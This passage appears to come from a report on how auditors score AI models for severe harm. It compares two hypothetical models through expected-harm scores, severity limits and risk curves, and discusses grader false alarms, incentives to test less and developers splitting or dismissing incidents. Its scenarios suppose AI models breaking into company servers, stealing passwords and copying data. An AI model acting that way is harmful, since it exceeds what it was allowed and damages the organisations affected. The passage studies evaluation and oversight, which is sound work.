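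The score is also very sensitive to false alarms. If the automated grader mislabels one of Model A's 10,000 runs as a break-in, the auditor estimates 1,000 break-ins a year. The table shows the result if nobody corrects the mistake and the auditor otherwise counts only observed events.

| Verdict on Model A | Without the false alarm | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 10,000 units a year | 10 million units a year |
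| Score with an exponent of 2 | 10,000 | 100 billion |
| Limit of one severe event in ten years | Passes | Exceeds the limit 10,000 times over |
| Whole curve | Ends at 1 unit of harm | Continues to 10,000 units, at 1,000 events a year |

The mistake decides the verdict even without a severity weight. A grader that wrongly reports a break-in once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in this audit. For Model B, only about 1 in 1,000 reported break-ins would be real. But there would be very few reports, so people could investigate each one before it enters the score.

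### A separate limit for severe events

The auditor could instead set a limit on severe events that applies however well the model behaves elsewhere. This fits the European code best, because the code requires a developer to find each systemic risk acceptable as well as the total. With a limit of one event of 10,000 units every ten years, Model A passes and Model B fails, if the auditor knows their true rates.

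The auditor sees only test results, and a carelessly written rule would reward developers for testing less. Suppose a model fails if it causes any severe event in testing. Model B has a 99.9% chance of passing after 10,000 runs, but only a 37% chance after 10 million. The auditor can reverse this incentive by requiring evidence that the rate of severe events is below the limit, so that more clean runs help the developer. Very few developers could meet that requirement with ordinary tests alone, so the auditor would also have to accept evidence from safeguards and from exercises designed to tempt the model.

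A developer can also try to keep each event below the limit by splitting one incident into several. It might record stealing a password, entering a company's server and copying its data as three events of a few thousand units each. The auditor can prevent this by specifying before testing begins that steps with a common cause count as one event, but will still have to judge difficult cases.

A false alarm is most damaging when a single run can lead to rejection, because no other result can compensate for it. One mislabelled run can then block the release of a harmless model. The auditor could suspend the verdict while people examine the run, and reject the model only if they confirm that it broke in. The delay does little harm when the release can wait a few days. But a developer under pressure may use the review to dismiss a real break-in as, for example, a fault in the test environment,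 so people outside the company should take part.

### The whole curve

An auditor who publishes the whole curve doesn't have to choose a weight or a limit. Readers can see that Model A causes 10,000 small events a year and Model B one large event, and a hospital and a games company can reach different conclusions from the same plot. Readers can also see how much a false alarm matters. One reported break-in in 10,000 runs gives a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 5,600 break-ins a year, and the auditor can label that part of the curve as depending on a single run.

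The auditor still has to decide where to plot events that nobody observed, and a developer that draws its own curve can leave them out. A developer can also quote selectively from an accurate curve. For example, Model B's developer could truthfully advertise that its model misbehaves 10,000 times less often than Model A, while Model A's developer could truthfully say that its model has never done serious damage.

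The larger problem is that somebody still has to approve or refuse the release. The curves of Models A and B cross, so a regulator must apply a weight or a limit to reach a decision. If an auditor publishes the curve without a recommendation, that choice passes to whoever controls the release, which under the European code is the developer.
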